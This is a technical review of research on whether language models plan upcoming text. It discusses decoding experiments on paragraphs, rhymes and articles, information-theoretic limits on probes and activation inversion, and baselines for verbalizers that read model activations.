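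Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode whole paragraphs. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, write up to a million texts from prompts that each gave a title, a vague list of topics and an approximate length. The model handles the blank line before a paragraph as one token. The researchers saved the activations at that token and used two decoders to reconstruct the next paragraph from them.

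- **Continuation ParaScope** needs no training. A fresh copy of the model gets an empty prompt with nothing but a paragraph break. The saved activations replace the copy's own activations at the break in every layer, and the copy then writes up to 128 tokens.
- **TAE ParaScope** uses SONAR, a text autoencoder whose vectors have 1,024 numbers. A linear map, trained on 100,000 examples, takes what the last 12 layers added to the state at the break and predicts the SONAR vector of the coming paragraph. SONAR's decoder then writes it out.

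Unlike Rep2Text, both methods read many layers at their one token position.

The table compares their output with the paragraph the model actually wrote. GPT-4o-mini rated the subject and the details. The subject column gives the share of paragraphs in a related field or closer. Dashes mark values the paper shows only in a chart or not at all.

| Source of the paragraph | Cosine similarity | Related subject | Basic details shared | Supporting facts shared |
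|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| First five real tokens | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Full earlier text | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |
| Original passed through SONAR | 0.94 | – | – | – |

The last row is the ceiling for TAE ParaScope, since even a perfectly predicted vector would lose a little in SONAR's decoder.

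TAE ParaScope recovers a paragraph's subject better than its specifics. When the original paragraph was about migraine triggers, TAE ParaScope wrote a repetitive paragraph about managing migraines, while Continuation ParaScope wrote a fluent one about sleep. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, TAE ParaScope described a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne. Continuation ParaScope produced a template for a conference report, with blanks for the year, the place and the field.

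Pochinkov and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to five or more tokens of future context. They mean that the decoders' paragraphs were about as similar to the original as those the model wrote from only the original's first five tokens, not that the decoders recovered those tokens. Five tokens can be very little help. In one example, the original and Continuation ParaScope's version both start with "In conclusion, the concept of", but the original is about meritocracy and the decoded version is about nothingness. Embedding models also tend to give extra weight to the start of a text, so a shared opening may raise the similarity more than it should.

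### Could the decoders have guessed the topic?

The baselines don't rule out the possibility that a decoder recovers only the topic from the activations. A decoder that learned only that the text is an article about migraines could write another paragraph about migraines and score well above the blank context. This is realistic, since Rep2Text could usually recover a passage's topic from a single state.

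Pochinkov and colleagues didn't include a fairer baseline, in which a language model would write the next paragraph from only the preceding paragraph or only the title. Their closest comparison, the model's second attempt from the full earlier text, scored 0.82. The earlier text alone therefore supports a far better prediction than either decoder made, and there is no way to tell from these scores whether the activations added any information beyond that text.

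Their test on whole documents has the same problem. A larger Llama model condensed each finished text into a short outline, and a linear map predicted the outline's SONAR vector from the state at the end of the prompt. The decoded outlines were in a related field or closer in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the real ones. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, became one about "small-scale dinosaurs". The prompt already contained the title and the topics, so it could account for all of the 54%.

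### Layers and the paragraph break

Two further experiments used prompts that ask for two paragraphs on unrelated subjects. This makes the current paragraph useless for guessing the next one.

In the first, the model had to write about cleaning a house and then about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. Pochinkov and colleagues combined activations from the early layers of one version with activations from the later layers of the other, and checked which subject Continuation ParaScope wrote about. Swapping any of the first 25 layers made almost no difference. Layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, and the effect jumped again at the final layer, which directly determines the first word. The paper gives a total of 42 layers here, which can't be Llama-3.2-3B but matches Gemma-2-9B, the model in their other two-topic experiment. The layer pattern therefore comes from a different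 model than the main scores, and from a single pair of subjects.

The other experiment used 20 pairs of topics to test when the next topic becomes readable. Similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 just before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model forms its plan for a paragraph mostly when it reaches the break.

But the low score before the break may partly reflect the decoder. Continuation ParaScope has the model continue from the saved state, and from the middle of a sentence it would naturally finish that sentence. A topic stored for the next paragraph might never come up within 128 tokens. When the researchers replaced a token five places before the real break with an artificial break, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45. The model could therefore retrieve the next topic early when a break prompted it.

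The prompt names both topics, so attention could copy the second topic from the prompt into the current state when the model needs it, which would explain the jump at the break. The state would then contain useful information about what comes next, but that information was already in the prompt. If this explanation is right, someone monitoring a single state could detect the next paragraph's topic only shortly before the model starts writing about it.

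### Ordinary prose at longer distances

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three models continue passages of ordinary, mostly English text from a large collection, and trained linear decoders on the models' activations to predict the token *k* places ahead. The decoders got steadily worse with distance. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a list of the most frequent tokens, in any layer of any model.

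Part of this may be due to the decoders. A linear decoder for Gemma-3-27B maps 5,376 activation values to scores for 262,208 tokens, which takes about 1.4 billion weights. Ma and Rui trained on 1,000 passages, or roughly 100,000 token positions. A decoder with so many weights and so few training examples could easily miss a weak signal.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, decoded much less detailed information about future text, but from further ahead. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model divided each story into its main events, about 12 on average, and labelled each event as a change within a character, a change between characters, a change in the outside world, or a combination of these. They then used linear decoders to predict the labels of upcoming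 events from the state at the end of the current one.

Unlike Pochinkov and colleagues, they also built predictors that use only the past text. These are the same kind of linear decoder, trained on sentence embeddings of the story so far. The scores below are for the next event and measure how well a decoder ranks events that have a label above those that don't, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Score from activations | Lead over label frequencies | Lead over the better text predictor |
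|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |

In all four models, the activations predicted event types better than label frequencies did for at least the next four events, or about a third of a story. They reliably beat the text predictors only for the next event. Without that comparison, the results would have looked like evidence that the models plan far into the story.

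Even the lead in predicting the next event could shrink. An embedding followed by a linear decoder is a fairly weak way to extract information from a story, and a language model given the same text might predict the next event better. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't show that the past text lacks the information.

### Reasoning tasks

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer is a clear target for a decoder because it is future text with one correct value. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a decoder on such answers in 12 tasks, from simple algorithms to general knowledge. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. Their decoder is a small network that converts a state into a form the model's output layer can read.

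One task asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models count through the digits in writing. After the second-to-last digit, the decoder's probability for the correct answer was still 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, it was 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. The whole sequence is in the prompt, so a model with enough computation per token could have computed the answer before it started counting, but these models evidently did not.

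On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the decoder often did better than chance from the first few tokens of the reasoning. But these early guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning.

The decoder also predicted individual tokens up to eight places ahead. For the smaller model, its top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Beyond that, accuracy declined on most tasks and stayed high only where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern, such as counting digits. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B. That model's reasoning is about ten times as long and presumably less regular, so the gap may reflect differences in the text more than in how far ahead the models plan.

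Xu and colleagues found a similar shortcut when they predicted the total length of the reasoning. Their predictions were good for the digit task, where a longer sequence takes longer to count, but poor for another task. In that task, the length depends on the path between two points in a network, which the model can't determine as easily from the prompt.

### Choosing "a" or "an"

None of the experiments on reasoning changed the activations to see whether the model's output would change. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that such a test is essential. By their definition, a model plans only if it has an internal representation that leads it to write a particular later word and also shapes the preceding words so that the later word fits.

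The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" naturally ends with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to represent the noun in some form before it writes the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with 458 descriptions of professions and objects on Qwen-3 models of different sizes. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases rose with model size and passed 80% in the 14-billion-parameter model.

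They then looked for the cause with transcoders, which are networks trained to break down the work of a feed-forward layer into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. At the word "is", the 14-billion-parameter model has active features for "accountant", which in turn activate features that favour "an". When "an" was correct, setting the planning features to zero made it less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely. Multiplying random features by five didn't make it more likely. Neither change to the planning features had much effect when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the usual choice anyway.

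The smaller models can work out the later word, but they do it too late. In a related task, the prompt describes a group of animals, some of which leave, and the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number remaining. Small models got the number right but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", because they could do the arithmetic only after they had chosen the verb.

This is some of the best evidence of planning in an open model, because the planned word affects the word before it. But the planned word is only one word past the next one.

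### Rhymes

A rhyming couplet requires a longer reach. Ma and Rui use this example:

- She felt a sudden sense of fright,
- and hoped that dawn would end the night.

In their tests, the second rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. A linear decoder at the break predicted this word far better than the decoders for ordinary text predicted a token at the same distance. In all three model families, the largest model had clearly more information about the rhyme at the break than at the first token of the second line. For Gemma-3, the gap in decoding accuracy between these two positions grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

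To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui ran them on pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one position, in all layers at once, from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear".

| Model | Activations replaced at the rhyme word | Activations replaced at the line break |
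|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the information at the line break. Around layer 30, five attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) copy the rhyme from the end of the first line to the break, and the model uses it from there. The other models take the rhyme directly from the rhyme word. Their states at the break also contain the rhyme, but changing those states has almost no effect. The 67% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of lines, but the contrast with the other models is large.

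Hanna and Ameisen found much the same in Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter model shows little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. Near the end of the line, features that signal an approaching line end direct attention back to the first line, and the model retrieves the sound it has to match. When the researchers replaced the features for that sound with those of another rhyme, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of around 60%. But the words leading up to the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models had stored a sound, with little sign that they had chosen a word and built the line around it. Researchers at Anthropic had reported such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, based on an experiment that edited the rhyme.

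A few couplets showed more. Some of Qwen-3's features represent a specific word, such as "night", shortly before the model writes it. Boosting these features in the middle of simple children's stories often made the model write that word, and larger models more often built a fitting phrase around it, such as "in the night". Such features were rare, and the phrases were only a few words long.

### Decodable content that the model hardly uses

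Hanna and Ameisen also repeated an earlier kind of experiment in which a model continues a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. A decoder could often predict which of four common animals the model would choose from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the decoder scored 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in nearly every layer.

They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original, so the state that the decoder had read did not determine the choice in most cases. The earlier part of the prompt was still available through attention, and the model may have recomputed the animal from it.

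Jung and colleagues found a milder version of this in stories. They took the direction in OLMo's activations that best predicts a coming change between characters and added it to the activations throughout the story. At high strengths, adding the direction raised the share of such events and subtracting it lowered the share, with some loss of quality. The same method did not give comparable control over Gemma, even though Gemma's events were the easiest to decode.

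### Why rhymes and structured tasks show more

Past text limits future text much more in some tasks than in others. When the first line of a rhyming couplet ends in "fright", the sound at the end of the second line is nearly fixed, even though the words before it can vary. In ordinary prose, almost any word could come eight tokens later, and if the model samples its words, that word isn't yet determined. The rhyme constraint also makes the rhyme results harder to interpret, because a decoder that recovers "fright" from the state at the line break, which is a kind of inversion, has a good chance of producing a word that rhymes with it from that word alone.

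The targets also differ in difficulty. A decoder that predicts even or odd chooses between two options, and Jung and colleagues' decoders only had to decide whether each of three labels applied. Ma and Rui's decoder for ordinary text had to pick from more than 100,000 tokens. A little information about the future text might be enough for the easier tasks but useless for the harder one. The range of "a third of a story" is compatible with the limit of eight tokens because they refer to different amounts of detail.

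Training also affects what a model plans. Writing "a" before "accountant" is an immediate error, so training rewards working out the noun early. Most words in a paragraph don't depend on what comes ten words later, so the model can work out later words when it reaches them. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting easier ways to reduce their errors, and separately for each kind of task. This would explain why a model can plan ahead to choose the right article but not to rhyme a couplet.

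A fixed structure doesn't help a decoder recover results the model hasn't computed yet. When a model counts digits, a decoder can predict the form of its reasoning many tokens ahead, because each step looks like the one before. But the decoder can't read the result of the count until the model has finished counting.

Larger models tend to plan more, but size alone isn't enough. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in any of these experiments, makes almost no use of the rhyme at the line break, while a Gemma model less than half its size does use it. Hanna and Ameisen suspect, but did not test, that the type of training may matter. In ordinary training, the text supplies the right article even if the model would have chosen the wrong one, so poor planning has little effect on the words that follow. Under reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may lead it to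 plan more.

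## Does inversion set an upper limit on readable plans?

Decoders have recovered far more of the text a model has read than of the text it is about to write. A well-known theorem limits how much an activation can reveal about the future text, but that limit depends on the past text itself, not on how much of it an attack recovers. So if an attack recovers half of the past text from an activation, it doesn't follow that nobody could read more than that about the future text.

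### The argument from data processing

Let *X* be the text so far, *A* an activation that the model computes from it, and *F* the future text. The argument has three premises:

1. *A* is a function of *X*. With fixed weights, the same text always produces the same activation.
2. *F* depends only on *X* and on chance. The random draws that pick each token happen after the model has computed *A*, and they are independent of it.
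3. Applying a function to data can't add information about anything else. This is the data-processing inequality.

Information here means mutual information, the standard measure that goes back to Claude Shannon. It is the average number of bits by which one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

*I*(*F*; *A*) = *H*(*F*) − *H*(*F* | *A*)

*H*(*F*) is the average of −log₂ *p* over many texts, where *p* is the probability of the future text. *H*(*F* | *A*) is the uncertainty about the future text that remains for someone who has the activation.

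The inequality takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose someone has both the text and the activation. We can count their information about the future in either order:

*I*(*F*; *X*, *A*) = *I*(*F*; *X*) + *I*(*F*; *A* | *X*)

*I*(*F*; *X*, *A*) = *I*(*F*; *A*) + *I*(*F*; *X* | *A*)

The last term in the first line is what the activation adds for someone who already has the text. It is zero, because that person could compute the activation. Therefore

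*I*(*F*; *A*) = *I*(*F*; *X*) − *I*(*F*; *X* | *A*) ≤ *I*(*F*; *X*)

If the activation also determines the text, as the injectivity theorem implies for nearly all models, then *I*(*F*; *X* | *A*) is zero too, and the activation contains exactly as much information about future text as the past text does. Rounding can reduce this amount but cannot increase it.

The first premise assumes that the reader of the text also knows the model's weights. Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food. An untrained copy given only the questions got none of the answers right, since the questions don't contain them and the copy hadn't been trained on the biographies. An activation can therefore reveal things that the text can't to a reader without the weights, but not to a reader with the weights and unlimited time.

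The limit is hard to measure. A natural estimate comes from running the model again from the full text, which gave a similarity of 0.82 in the experiments by Pochinkov and colleagues. This estimate can be too low, because a better guess than a second run may exist. If a model writes "tired" 70% of the time and "wide" 30% of the time, two runs agree in 58% of cases, while always guessing "tired" is right in 70%. A very good decoder could therefore in principle score above 0.82.

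### A limit that holds from the first layer

The trouble with this limit is that it is the same in every layer, including layers where the model can't have planned anything yet.

Von Strauss extended the injectivity theorem to every layer, and the original proof by Nikolaou and colleagues shows why one layer is enough. The proof separates two prompts that end in the same token by using a single attention head in the first layer and having the later layers pass the result on unchanged. The theorem requires vectors of at least four numbers and at least one attention head per layer, and every large model meets both conditions.

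Inversion can recover earlier text from a token's vector only after the first attention step. Before that step, the vector at the final "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" contains only the token and perhaps its position, so it would be the same if "chicken" were replaced with "duck".

After one layer, the last-token state therefore already contains all the information about future text that the prompt contains. The theorem also covers an untrained model with random weights, which outputs gibberish. At a temperature near zero, the prompt completely determines this gibberish, so the first-layer state does too.

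Being able to recover a prompt from a model's activations implies little about whether the model has planned its answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the product of two 20-digit numbers that nobody has ever multiplied. The first-layer state determines the prompt, and the prompt determines the product, so the state also determines the product. By Shannon's measure, the state contains every digit of the correct answer, well over 100 bits, even though the model hasn't computed it.

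This causes a problem for definitions of planning based on decoding. Pochinkov and colleagues count a model as planning at some scale if information about content at that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. They warn that a sufficiently complex decoder might infer plans that aren't there. An unlimited decoder would always do this, so every model would count as planning everything its prompt determines.

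In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about grammar. Researchers had been training probes, small decoders that each read one property from a model's vectors, to find out how much models like BERT learn about parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues used the data-processing inequality to show that, if no two sentences share a vector, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, whatever BERT has learned. Researchers using a perfect probe would therefore learn about language but not about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues suggested instead studying how easy the information is to extract, but they didn't define ease of extraction.

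### Information that a decoder can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives one definition of usable information, using the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. By Shannon's measure, the message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it.

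Their measure therefore starts with a family V of decoders, for instance all linear ones. A decoder *f* assigns a probability to each possible future text, with or without the activation. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any decoder in the family can achieve:

*H*ᵥ(*F* | *A*) = min over *f* in V of the average of −log₂ *f*(*F* given *A*)

Usable information is the amount by which the activation lowers this cost:

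*I*ᵥ(*A* → *F*) = *H*ᵥ(*F*) − *H*ᵥ(*F* | *A*)

Here *H*ᵥ(*F*) is the lowest loss a decoder in V can achieve without the activation. If V contains every possible decoder, the quantity above is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear decoders that predict a number and assume a fixed error variance, it is proportional to the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

A small example shows how much the family matters. A prompt gives two numbers, and the model has to write whether their sum is odd. Suppose the state contains a value *a*, which is 1 if the first number is odd and 0 otherwise, and a value *b* defined the same way for the second number. All four combinations of *a* and *b* are equally likely, and the sum is odd when exactly one of them is 1.

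A linear decoder gets no information from this state about whether the sum is odd. It adds up separate evidence from *a* and *b*, but neither provides any on its own, because the sum is odd half the time whether that bit is 0 or 1. A decoder that can also multiply *a* by *b* can compute the answer as *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. If a later layer computes the answer and adds it to the state, the linear decoder can read it too.

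| Decoder | State contains *a* and *b* | State also contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Can multiply *a* by *b* | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Only the linear decoder's result depends on whether the model has already computed the future text, because the stronger decoder computes that text itself.

The same holds for the two 20-digit numbers. A linear decoder could read very little of the product from the first layer, because most digits of the product depend on many digits of both numbers. If the model computes the product in a later layer, a linear decoder might read it there. A decoder that can recover the prompt and run the model on it gets the model's answer from any layer. Even the model's own remaining layers are a decoder of this kind, at least for the next token. Once a family includes decoders this strong, the usable information returns to Shannon's limit and no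 longer depends on how much of its computation the model has completed.

Computation can therefore create usable information, even though it cannot increase mutual information, by the data-processing inequality. These facts are consistent because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing can make existing information easier to use without adding any. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes this as one of three apparent paradoxes in information theory and traces it to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. It proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer.

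A stronger family doesn't always yield more usable information, since it may also predict better without the activation. A language model used as a decoder can predict "York" after "New" from the statistics of English. This lowers *H*ᵥ(*F*), so the same correct prediction from the activation counts as less usable information.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

In practice, choosing a family means choosing a probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Their probes read parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "chicken" might always be tagged as a verb, and trained probes to predict these tags. ELMo's vectors can't contain the random tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each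 word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large network is almost as good at the meaningless one. It recovers the word from the vector, then looks up the random tag it learned for that word in training. A future-text decoder could similarly recover the prompt, then use what it learned in training about how such texts continue. More generally, Hewitt and Liang note that if a vector preserves its input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from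 it.

Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by selectivity. They argue for always using the most accurate probe available, because any probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information and the most accurate one gives the tightest bound. They are right if the aim is to measure mutual information, but we already know the mutual information from injectivity. For plans, we want to know what the model has computed, and a deliberately weak probe suits that aim better, as the odd-sum example shows.

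Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show how far estimates can be from the theory. They compared BERT's vectors with those from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. They assume that BERT's vector determines the word, so it must contain at least as much information about the word's part of speech as fastText's vector does. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was no higher than the one for fastText, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute this to limited training data. So even in a simple experiment, an inequality that must be true can appear to fail. A small gap between two inversion attacks or two layers may also come from the decoders rather than from the information in the vectors.

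*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks as a baseline for probes. But they work less well for decoders that are themselves language models. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), such a decoder got 74% of the random tags right, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. This gap, its selectivity, was the smallest of any probe tested, which would make it the worst probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. A pretrained language model can apparently learn arbitrary tags quickly, so its score on random tags may reflect this skill more than any weakness in how it reads the vectors.

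A better control targets the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing how early a state is. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen-2.5-7B on a ranking score with a maximum of 1, so position alone can't explain the results. For probes that predict future text, the main shortcut is to infer it from the past text, which is much harder to hold fixed than position.

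Even a correct reading of a state may not predict what the model writes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studies cases in which the state contains the right answer but the model writes a wrong one. It divides the information the output carries about the correct answer by the information available in the state. If the state identifies the right option among four (2 bits) and the output carries only half a bit about it, the ratio is 0.25. With unlimited decoders, the available information would again be whatever the prompt contains. The paper suggests estimating it from probe performance, so the estimate again depends on the choice of decoder.

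### A 16-bit example

A made-up example shows why a recovery rate doesn't limit what a decoder can read about the future. The past text has 16 independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only 3 of them affect what comes next. The future text has 5 bits. Three are copies of those 3 past bits, and the other 2 depend on random draws the program hasn't made yet.

By the data-processing inequality, no activation can contain more than 3 bits of information about this future. The table compares three possible states.

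| State contains | Past bits recovered | Chance of guessing the whole past | Future bits known | Chance of guessing the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 bits | 100% | 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 in 4 |
| Only the 3 relevant bits | 19% | 1 in 8,192 | 3 of 5 | 1 in 4 |
| Only the 13 other bits | 81% | 1 in 8 | 0 of 5 | 1 in 32 |

Inversion recovers all of the past from the first state but reveals only 60% of the future. From the second state, it recovers 19% of the past and almost never gets the whole past right, but that state is just as good as the first for predicting the future. Inversion looks quite successful on the third state, even though that state is useless for prediction.

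A recovery rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much of the future a decoder can read. A state can lose most of the past and still keep everything that matters later, and an attack can recover most of the past but miss the part that matters. Perfect recovery is a partial exception, because anyone with the whole text and the model can run the model on that text. But even one error can remove this advantage. If an attack recovers 39 of the 40 digits in the multiplication prompt, its recovery rate for the digits is 97.5%, but the product calculated from them is wrong.

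Injectivity means that real states differ whenever the prompts differ, but the past can still be out of reach for any practical decoder, as in the second state. Suppose a prompt asks for the product of two 500-digit primes, and a state contains only the product. The product determines both primes, apart from their order, so by Shannon's measure almost nothing is missing. A decoder could read the model's answer straight from the state, but to recover the prompt it would have to factor a number of about 1,000 digits, which no publicly known method can do in a practical amount of time. Xu and colleagues make the same point about functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, where usable information can be high in one direction and low in the other.

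Real models have some reason to develop states like the second one. Badger points out that predicting any single token usually requires only a small part of the earlier text, although nobody can know in advance which part. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides a more direct example. Researchers gave language models sequences from a hidden Markov model, an artificial process that moves between hidden states and emits symbols. The best possible prediction requires only the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, so the rest of the past can be discarded. Linear decoders recovered these probabilities well from the activations, but failed almost completely when the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the activations or replaced them with random ones. The models had summarized the parts of each sequence that matter for its future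 in a form that a simple decoder can read.

The activations may still contain much of the rest of the sequence. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) compared the directions in which the states of different prompts differ with the directions in which a small change to the state most affects the next-token probabilities. In the middle layers of five models, the overlap was between 0.33 and 0.77, on a scale from 0 (entirely separate) to 1 (identical). Much of what distinguishes prompts therefore has little effect on the next token. Some of it could still affect later tokens, which Bell's measure doesn't cover.

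On long passages, Rep2Text loses most of the wording but usually gets the topic right, which puts its results between the first two rows of the table. The topic may be nearly all that is needed to guess the subject of the next paragraph, but the lost wording could matter far more for predicting a name or a number.

### Decoders that work only through recovered text

There is one kind of decoder for which inversion really does set an upper limit. It first recovers a text *R* from the activation and then makes a prediction *P* from *R* alone, without going back to the activation. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the data-processing inequality to each step from a model's input to its output, and the same method works here:

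*I*(*F*; *P*) ≤ *I*(*F*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*F*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*F*; *X*)

Each step can lose information about the future but can't add any. If the inverter misses the name of the city where a story is set, the second stage can only guess it from the rest of the recovered text.

This is the strongest case for treating inversion as a bound, and it applies to more than a few artificial decoders. A verbalizer might internally recover the prompt from an activation, then answer from the prompt and its own knowledge. If so, better inversion would improve its predictions, and the recovered text would set an upper limit on their accuracy.

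Even here, the limit depends on which parts of the text the inverter recovers, not on its overall score. In the 16-bit example, an inverter that recovers 8 bits, only one of them relevant, gives the second stage 1 bit about the future, while an inverter that recovers only the 3 relevant bits gives it 3.

The limit also applies only to that decoder. Another decoder could read all 3 relevant bits directly from the activation even if the first recovered only one. This is possible because *I*(*F*; *R*) can be much smaller than *I*(*F*; *A*) in the chain.

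The two-stage decoder is therefore more useful as a baseline than as a limit. If a direct decoder does no better than the baseline, its success gives no reason to think that it read a plan. If it does better, the main explanations are that the inverter missed some relevant text or that the activation contains the result of a computation the second stage couldn't perform. Only the latter involves anything like a plan. Li and colleagues built a baseline of this kind for verbalizers.

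A perfect inverter would remove the first explanation. The direct decoder would then have to be compared with one of equal strength that receives the actual text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a quantity that fits this comparison, the usable information in one variable beyond what another already provides. For an activation and the text behind it, this is

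*H*ᵥ(*F* | *X*) − *H*ᵥ(*F* | *X*, *A*)

The result is always zero with unlimited decoders, because they could compute the activation from the text, but it can be positive with limited ones. In the odd-sum example, a linear decoder that already has *a* and *b* from the text gains nothing from a state that contains only *a* and *b*, but it gains 1 bit from a state that also contains the answer. A decoder that can multiply *a* by *b* gains nothing from either state.

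## Telling a stored plan from text recovered by the decoder

Suppose a verbalizer, a language model that turns another model's activations into words, gets the activation at the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and reports that the next line of the poem will end in "rabbit". The verbalizer may have found a plan in the activation, or it may have recovered "carrot" and "grab it" and worked out a likely rhyme, as any language model could from the text alone. This second possibility is called the text-inversion confound.

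The verbalizer's own knowledge is a second confound. When asked which animal the carrot poem will mention, it can answer "rabbit" without using the activation.

### Questions that the text already answers

Li and colleagues (September 2025, revised May 2026) measured how well verbalizers do when they read only the input text. They used six sets of questions from earlier work on verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses or which company makes a product. The target model reads a short text that names the country or product, and the verbalizer has to answer from the target's activations.

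Li and colleagues tested two verbalizers. LIT is a model trained to answer questions from all the activations of one layer. Patchscopes needs no training, works from a single activation, and tries each layer of the verbalizer in turn. They counted Patchscopes as correct if any of these attempts contained the right answer.

They then compared the verbalizers with two baselines in which the answering model never receives an activation. In the text-only baseline, an ordinary copy of the model gets the original text and the question. In the inversion baseline, a separate inverter first recovers the text from the activations, and an ordinary copy then answers from the recovered text. These are average accuracies over the six sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

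| Method | Works from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Original text | 64% |
| LIT | All activations of a layer | 64% |
| Inversion baseline | Text recovered from all activations | 64% |
| Patchscopes, every layer tried | One activation | 38% |
| Inversion baseline | Text recovered from one activation | 31% |
| Patchscopes, one attempt | One activation | 10% |

LIT does no better than a model that only reads the text. This doesn't prove that LIT works by recovering the text, but the results on these questions can't rule it out.

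The inverter recovered the text almost perfectly from all the activations, with a BLEU score of 95, but its best score from a single activation was only 13. For example, it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The inversion baseline still came fairly close to Patchscopes when Patchscopes was allowed all its attempts, and easily beat it when it was allowed only one. A rough reconstruction can be enough to answer many questions, so a low inversion score doesn't rule out the text-inversion confound.

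### Facts that only the target model knows

To avoid both confounds, Li and colleagues needed facts that were in neither the text nor the verbalizer's memory, so they taught the target model biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a country of origin and a favourite food. The verbalizer then had to name one of a person's attributes from the target's activations on a text that mentioned that person.

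In the easiest version, the attributes fit the names, so a person with a Brazilian name might come from Brazil. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but an ordinary model that had never seen the biographies got 36% from the name alone. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to between 0% and 8%, depending on the attribute. The verbalizers were then more likely to give the attribute that suited the name than the one the target model had learned. In the hardest version, where both the people and the attributes were made up, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes.

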